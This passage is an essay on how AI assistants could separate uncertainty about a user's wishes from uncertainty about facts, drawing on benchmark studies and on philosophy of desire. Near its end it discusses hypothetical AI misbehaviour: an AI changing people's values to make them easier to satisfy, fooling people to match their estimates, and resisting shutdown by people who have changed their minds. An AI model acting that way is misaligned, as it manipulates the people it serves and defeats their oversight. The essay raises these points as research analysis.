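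Researchers have built parts of such a test for language models. In *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) wrote 539 sets of three matched questions. In each set, one question has a single right answer, one has several, and one is too vague to answer without clarification. They tested 16 ways of measuring uncertainty on five models, mostly small or from before 2026. They scored each method on how well it picked out bad responses, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. For the vague questions, answering without asking what the user meant counted as bad.

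Adding vague questions made every method worse. The best score on clear questions fell from 0.644 to 0.427. On vague questions, the models tended to settle on one reading and repeat the same answer, so their measured uncertainty was lower than on clear questions they got wrong. But when a question had several right answers, a model that knew them all would vary its answer and look unsure. A system that relies on agreement between its own answers would therefore ask for clarification too rarely when a request is vague, and check too much when several answers would do. However, the questions don't vary ambiguity and missing facts independently, so they aren't a full crossed test.

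Another approach is to remove a suspected cause and see whether the uncertainty falls. In *Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?*, Nan, He and colleagues (2025) had a language model read ten answers to the same question and judge why they differed. When they then clarified the questions, one small model's uncertainty fell by 37% on questions labelled ambiguous and by 24% on questions labelled as gaps in knowledge.

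The difference between the labels is in the expected direction, but it is modest. Part of each fall may be unrelated to clarification, since the researchers had selected questions on which the answers varied a lot, and a second set of answers would tend to vary less even without clarification. Adding an irrelevant sentence to some questions would show how large this effect is.

In a separate test on difficult physics questions, Nan and colleagues identified the missing knowledge and supplied it. GPT-4o's accuracy on the questions where it had been most uncertain rose from 29.6% to 72.2%. They did not test whether supplying knowledge also helped on questions labelled ambiguous. A fuller test would give every group of questions a clarification in one run and the missing facts in another.

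### Calibration and behaviour

Passing the crossed test would show that the estimates respond to the right causes, but not that their probabilities are accurate. To check whether the intent estimate is calibrated, researchers could collect cases in which an assistant gave one reading of a request a probability of about 0.7, ask the users what they had meant, and see whether about 70% confirm that reading. They would test the world estimate the same way, but by checking the facts. The cases should be a random sample, because those in which the assistant asked for clarification would probably be harder than average.

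An assistant can predict its own success accurately and still have both estimates wrong, so testing only that prediction is not enough. Suppose the right probabilities are 0.9 for the wish and 0.6 for the facts, but an assistant swaps them. Its overall confidence is still calibrated, because the chance that the room is right is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.58 either way. If asking and checking each subtract 3 points, the best plan is to check and then book, which is worth 8 − 3 = 5. This assistant asks instead, expecting 5, and gets 2 − 3 = −1 on average.

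Calibration and the crossed test also detect different faults. An assistant that always gave the same probability could be well calibrated on average but would fail the crossed test. Matsnev's agents, by contrast, stated separate scores but were far too confident in their actions.

Researchers would also have to test what the assistant does, because good estimates may not lead to good behaviour. In the four cases in the table, it should book, ask, check, or both ask and check. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) found that models could often recognise an ambiguous question when asked about it, but rarely requested clarification when they simply had to answer. The paper suggests that models learn not to show this awareness when training doesn't reward it, and recommends rewarding them for expressing uncertainty and asking questions.

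If training rewarded every question, an assistant could ask about everything. It would need all four cases, with a penalty for interrupting the user when the request is clear. Tests that contain only ambiguous requests would not detect unnecessary questions. They could also favour the models in *Do not Abstain! Identify and Solve the Uncertainty* (2025), which tended to attribute their uncertainty to an unclear question and seldom to their own inability to answer.

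An assistant might also learn the right step for each kind of task by habit. Researchers could check this by changing how easily it can ask or look things up. If the user is in a meeting, it should ask only when the answer matters more than usual. If the room records are out of date, it should rely on them less. Its two estimates should help predict these changes.

### Simulated users and deleted words

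These tests need many users who can say what they meant, so researchers usually have a language model play the user. A simulated user has a written goal, replies immediately and normally knows the answer. Real users may be unsure, misunderstand the question or hold false beliefs that the simulation doesn't include. An assistant that is well calibrated on simulated replies could therefore be badly calibrated on real ones.

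Even simulated users can be hard for an agent to predict. Oh and colleagues compared the probabilities that the agent's model assigned to the user's messages with those assigned by the separately instructed model that wrote them. The two sets of probabilities differed markedly on τ²-bench, a later version of τ-bench. The agent's probabilities were therefore a poor guide to what this user would say, and people's language differs from that of language models in further ways.

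The labels for intent are often artificial too. Researchers commonly delete words from a complete request and label the result ambiguous. But the deleted words may describe a fact the agent could find by itself, such as the location of a file. Or the remaining words may still make the user's meaning obvious, which may be why agents reliably completed some of the shortened requests in *LHAW*.

Writing a truly ambiguous request is harder than deleting a detail from a clear one. Goloburda and colleagues asked GPT-5 to remove context so that no reading was more natural than the others. The model had difficulty doing this, so human annotators had to check every question and rewrite many. A request with nothing deleted can also be ambiguous in ways its author never noticed, so labels based on deletion will count some ambiguous requests as clear.

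A better source of labels would be people with tasks of their own. Researchers could record each person's request, then ask what they meant by it before showing them any result, since seeing a result could change what they want. This would take longer than deleting words, and some people would not have decided what they wanted, but the labels would describe what someone actually intended.

Long tasks need labels at every step, because an agent that starts out unsure of the request may later be unsure only of the facts. Only four of the 44 agent benchmarks that Oh and colleagues surveyed assess every turn. Labelling every step is slow, because a task can run to more than a hundred steps and a person may need hours just to learn its rules. Li and colleagues have classified the steps in τ-bench, but a crossed test would also need to record what the user meant and which facts the agent could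 have found at each point.

If we judge only the end of a task, growing confidence can look like progress. On the telecoms tasks in τ²-bench, Oh and colleagues found that average uncertainty fell more sharply towards the end of failed runs than of successful ones. An agent may become surer because it has learned something, or because it has committed to a wrong reading of the request. Labels for each turn would show which had happened. They would also have to mark turns where several actions were equally good, since an agent can hesitate between those without lacking any information.

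## Is there always a line between wanting and believing?

To test whether an assistant keeps separate estimates of what a person wants and what is true, researchers have to label each doubt as being about wishes or facts, which isn't always possible. A wish may rest on a mistaken belief, or concern something that exists only in the person's mind. People may also have no settled preference yet, or may want something different once they know more.

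### Wishes that rest on a false belief

A traveller asks for a ticket on the eight o'clock train because they think it arrives first. In fact it stops everywhere, and the 8:15 express overtakes it. An assistant that knows the timetable has three options:

- It can serve the words and book the eight o'clock train. The traveller gets what they asked for and arrives later than they could have.
- It can serve the purpose and book the 8:15 without comment. The traveller probably arrives sooner, but may turn up at eight with the wrong ticket.
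- It can tell the traveller that the 8:15 arrives first, and ask which train to book.

The traveller might have another reason for choosing the eight o'clock, such as a friend who will be on it. Suppose the assistant thinks the probability of this is 0.2. As in the meeting-room example, the right booking is worth 10, the wrong one −10, and a message subtracts 1. Booking the eight o'clock is then worth 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 10 = −6, and booking for the arrival time is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6. Telling the traveller is worth 10 − 1 = 9. This is the best option unless the assistant is more than 95% sure that only the arrival time matters.

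Asking "Which train would you like?" is worth only 5, because the traveller would say "the eight o'clock" in either case. The assistant would learn nothing and should still book the 8:15. A useful message has to supply the missing fact or ask about the purpose.

*The Problem of Defective Desires* (Heathwood, 2005) distinguishes a *basic* desire, which is for something for its own sake, from an *instrumental* desire, which is for something a person thinks will lead to something else. For example, someone may want to turn on a CD player only because they want to hear the Pixies. Similarly, the wish for the eight o'clock train combines a wish to arrive early with a belief about the timetable, but an assistant can still separate the two.

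Facts can also count against satisfying a basic desire without showing that the desire was mistaken. In one of Heathwood's examples, a thirsty person wants to drink from a river, not knowing it is polluted. Quenching the thirst is good in itself, but the resulting illness frustrates many other desires, so the person is worse off overall. Heathwood is defending a theory of what makes a life go well, but an assistant could reason the same way, taking the person's basic desires as given and using accurate facts to work out how to satisfy them.

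Some philosophers think wanting is a kind of believing. *Desire Expectation Invariance* discusses the thesis that rational people desire something to the extent that they believe it is good. It gives a counterexample to one version and defends another, based on expected goodness. But even if that is right, believing that an early arrival would be good is different from believing that a particular train arrives first, because checking a timetable can correct only the second belief.

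An assistant that serves a person's purpose also acts on its own beliefs, which the person may not share. In a comment on Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020), the alignment researcher Abram Demski points out that if an AI believes the moon is made of blue cheese and the person doesn't, the person has good reason to distrust its plans, even if it knows exactly what they want. Demski concludes that an AI should also learn how people think beliefs ought to be formed, which may differ from how they actually form them. Most travellers would accept an official timetable over their own memory, but they might not accept an assistant's view on a disputed medical question. Telling them that view before acting on it gives them a chance to object.

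### Things that exist only in someone's picture of the world

The traveller and the assistant at least agree on what a train is, but Wentworth considers what happens when an AI and a person divide the world into different categories.

People mostly care about *latent variables*, which are things they infer rather than observe. Nobody directly observes another person's happiness, and a smile may be forced, but people want others to be happy, not just to look happy. They can even want things they will never be able to check. Someone might pay to have their name etched on a spacecraft leaving the solar system and want it to really be there, even though they would never find out if the engraver left it off.

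Wentworth then asks what an AI should do if someone wants ghosts to be happy but there are no ghosts. The *pointers problem* is to work out which things in the world, if any, correspond to the variables in a person's model of it. An AI that plans with the person's model may make wrong predictions, but the AI's own model may not include the things the person cares about. This is a problem for the joint belief over wishes and facts, because it assumes that every possible wish assigns a value to every possible state of the world.

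One reply is that many human concepts do match real patterns. Examining one tree tells you something about other trees, so even an AI with a very different model would probably have some use for the concept of a tree. In the comments, Wentworth expects translation between models to usually work.

Demski discusses a harder case, depression, in a follow-up, *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*. People talk about depression as a single condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. An AI might model each symptom in detail and have no variable for depression. It shouldn't then convince people that they are cured, or fall back on their cruder model.

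Demski suggests that the AI should use whatever model people believe tracks the things they care about. For example, patients may think that a distinguished psychiatrist judges their depression better than they do. The aim is for the AI's estimates to match the truth as people understand it, because an AI that aimed to match people's own estimates could succeed by fooling them.

This proposal helps, but it doesn't make the question purely factual. Suppose one treatment restores a patient's sleep but leaves their mood low, and another lifts their mood but leaves them sleeping badly. Research can show what each treatment does, but which one leaves the patient less depressed depends partly on how much each symptom matters, and the patient may be the best judge of that.

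The person in Demski's ghost example may not know what they would want if they stopped believing in ghosts. They justify honesty, hard work and loyalty to family by saying that these please the ghosts of their ancestors. If they learned that there are no ghosts, they might keep all these values and drop the explanation. They might give up everything they had justified that way, and be left with pleasures such as beauty and dancing. Or they might keep some of the values after working out which they would have held anyway. They may not trust their first reaction, so an AI that predicted it perfectly could still be wrong about what they would endorse after careful thought.

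### Preferences that are incomplete or not yet formed

An assistant can be uncertain about what a person prefers only if the person has a preference. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon study people who judge options by several criteria and have no fixed way of weighing those criteria against each other.

Suppose someone is choosing between two flats. Flat A scores 8 for location and 2 for space, while flat B scores 3 and 6. Neither is better in both respects, so the person may have no overall preference. This is different from finding them equally good. If they were equally good, a slightly improved B, with scores of 3.5 and 6.5, would be better than A. But someone who can't compare A with B may still be unable to compare A with the improved B.

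If a survey forces this person to choose, they might settle on a weight for location each time, and the weight might vary. Let d₁ and d₂ be the amounts by which option x beats option y in the two respects, t the average weight on the first respect, and τ the standard deviation of that weight. Benavoli and colleagues show that, if τ is small,

P(x chosen over y) ≈ Φ((t d₁ + (1 − t) d₂) / (τ |d₁ − d₂|)),

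where Φ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given point. For flats A and B, d₁ is 5 and d₂ is −4. If t is 0.5 and τ is 0.1, the person chooses A about 71% of the time. A reward model would treat the rest as preference noise, although the person has made no mistakes.

The pattern of choices can help distinguish incomplete preferences from ordinary error. Suppose flat C scores 7 for location and 1 for space, so A is better in both respects. A person with incomplete preferences will always choose A over C, whatever weights they use. A person who has one overall score for each flat but can't judge small differences will sometimes choose C. If that person also chose A over B 71% of the time, and made errors of the same size for every pair, they would choose C over A about 13% of the time.

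An assistant that mistakes incomplete preferences for error may also defer less. Benavoli and colleagues prove that an assistant certain of a person's preferences will never defer to them if incomplete preferences make their choices look noisy. They address this by letting people say that they can't compare two options. A rational person then no longer looks noisy, and neither acting at once nor doing nothing beats deferring to them. However, they assume that the person has a settled score for each option in each respect, and someone who has never thought about where to live may not have such scores.

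Experience can supply a missing preference. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a person who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if they tried it. The person doesn't know this and no record contains it, so asking wouldn't help, but offering a taste would.

Unformed preferences also make calibration harder to interpret. Suppose an assistant estimates, for each of many people, a 71% chance that they prefer flat A, and 71% of them choose A when asked. The assistant has predicted their answers well, but those who chose A may have had no preference until they were asked.

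### What would the person want if they knew everything?

One way to fill such gaps is to ask what a person would want if they were fully informed. Richard Brandt set out an influential version of this idea in 1979. In Railton's version (*Moral Realism*, 1986), we imagine giving a person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of themselves and their situation, and call this better-informed person A+. What is good for A depends on what A+ would want A to want if A+ were about to be in A's position. We can't use what A+ wants for themselves because A may have different needs, such as a need for information that A+ already has.

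Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. He doesn't realise that he is dehydrated. Milk would make him worse, while clear fluids would soon help, so Lonnie-Plus, a fully informed version of Lonnie, would want him to want clear fluids. Railton thinks facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make this true. A doctor might therefore know better than Lonnie what is good for him. On this view, some of what looked like uncertainty about a person's wishes is uncertainty about the world.

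Lonnie's basic wish to feel better doesn't change, so his case is still fairly like the train. The theory has more trouble when the information changes a person's basic wishes. Sobel summarises an objection he shares with Connie Rosati, Don Loeb and David Velleman (*Brandt's Definition of Good*, 1988). They doubt that anyone could have an accurate impression of every life open to them. Sobel's example is a first kiss. After experiencing a few possible first kisses, A+ could no longer experience another as someone who had never kissed anyone.

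A+ could perhaps forget each life before sampling the next. *Against utilitarianism*, a forum post that reconstructs the argument of Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), objects that A+ might then reach a different verdict after each life, with no obvious way to choose between the verdicts. A commenter on the post replies that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and some another, the two lives may be incomparable, which would make the theory less decisive but not necessarily wrong.

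In a review, Norlin (1995) sets out two further objections from Rosati. The first is that A+ needs empathy to understand how a blunt remark hurts a friend. If A has none, A may not care what A+ recommends, just as someone who hates chocolate has no reason to order the dessert that a chocolate-loving version of them would choose. Second, Rosati doubts that one adviser could fully appreciate both a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of deliberate insensitivity. Anyone adaptable enough to do so might have no personality of their own on which to base a preference for either. Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, responds to Rosati by counting people's ideals about who they want to be among their motivations.

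Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not that one is impossible. The objections also apply only to people who know everything about their options. They might not apply to a theory based on what someone would want if they knew all they were capable of knowing.

David Enoch asks why a theory based on people's desires should correct those desires at all. We replace the batteries in a watch because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. But if desires determine what is good for someone, better-informed desires seem to have no independent answer to get closer to. Sobel replies that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't really a desire for that thing as it is. A woman who longs to marry her school sweetheart, unaware that they are incompatible, wants a marriage she can't have. Despite his earlier criticisms, Sobel considers informed-desire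 theories the most plausible available. Zhuang (2025) argues that Railton's version either gives people no reason to care about its verdicts or is circular.

An assistant rarely needs a perfect forecast of a whole life. The traveller needs only one fact, about the 8:15, and learning it is unlikely to change what kind of person they are. The objections matter more when an assistant advises someone on a career or whether to have children, because it then has to choose which facts to present and how vividly. Railton acknowledges that informing people, or even asking them to reflect, may disturb the wishes we are trying to measure.

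Demski points out that an AI which is still uncertain about people's values, and aims to satisfy them, has an incentive to change those values so they are easier to satisfy. If it instead served people's values as they are at each moment, it would gain nothing by changing them later, but its goal would shift whenever their values did. If it served the values they had when they switched it on, its goal would be more stable, but it might resist being shut down by people who had since changed their minds.

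### Can the person or the world supply the answer?

For an assistant deciding what to do next, a practical test is whether the person or the world could supply the missing answer.

| Doubt | What the person can supply | What the world can supply |
|---|---|---|
| Which train to book | Why they chose the eight o'clock | Arrival times |
| Which treatment is better for depression | How much each symptom matters | The effect on each symptom |
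| What to do for someone who believed in ghosts | An answer after reflection, perhaps | Evidence about ghosts |
| Which flat someone prefers | A choice, or the reply that they can't compare them | More details of the flats |
| Whether someone would like pineapple | A guess | A taste |

The test works well for the train and the treatments, where the assistant can split the doubt into a question for the person and a question about the facts. With the pineapple, the answer comes from how the person reacts to the world, so the assistant needs to arrange for them to have an experience. With the flats, more details may help, but if the person still can't compare them, there is no preference left to discover. In Rosati's choice between a sympathetic life and an insensitive one, the person's answer may depend on which they have already begun to live.
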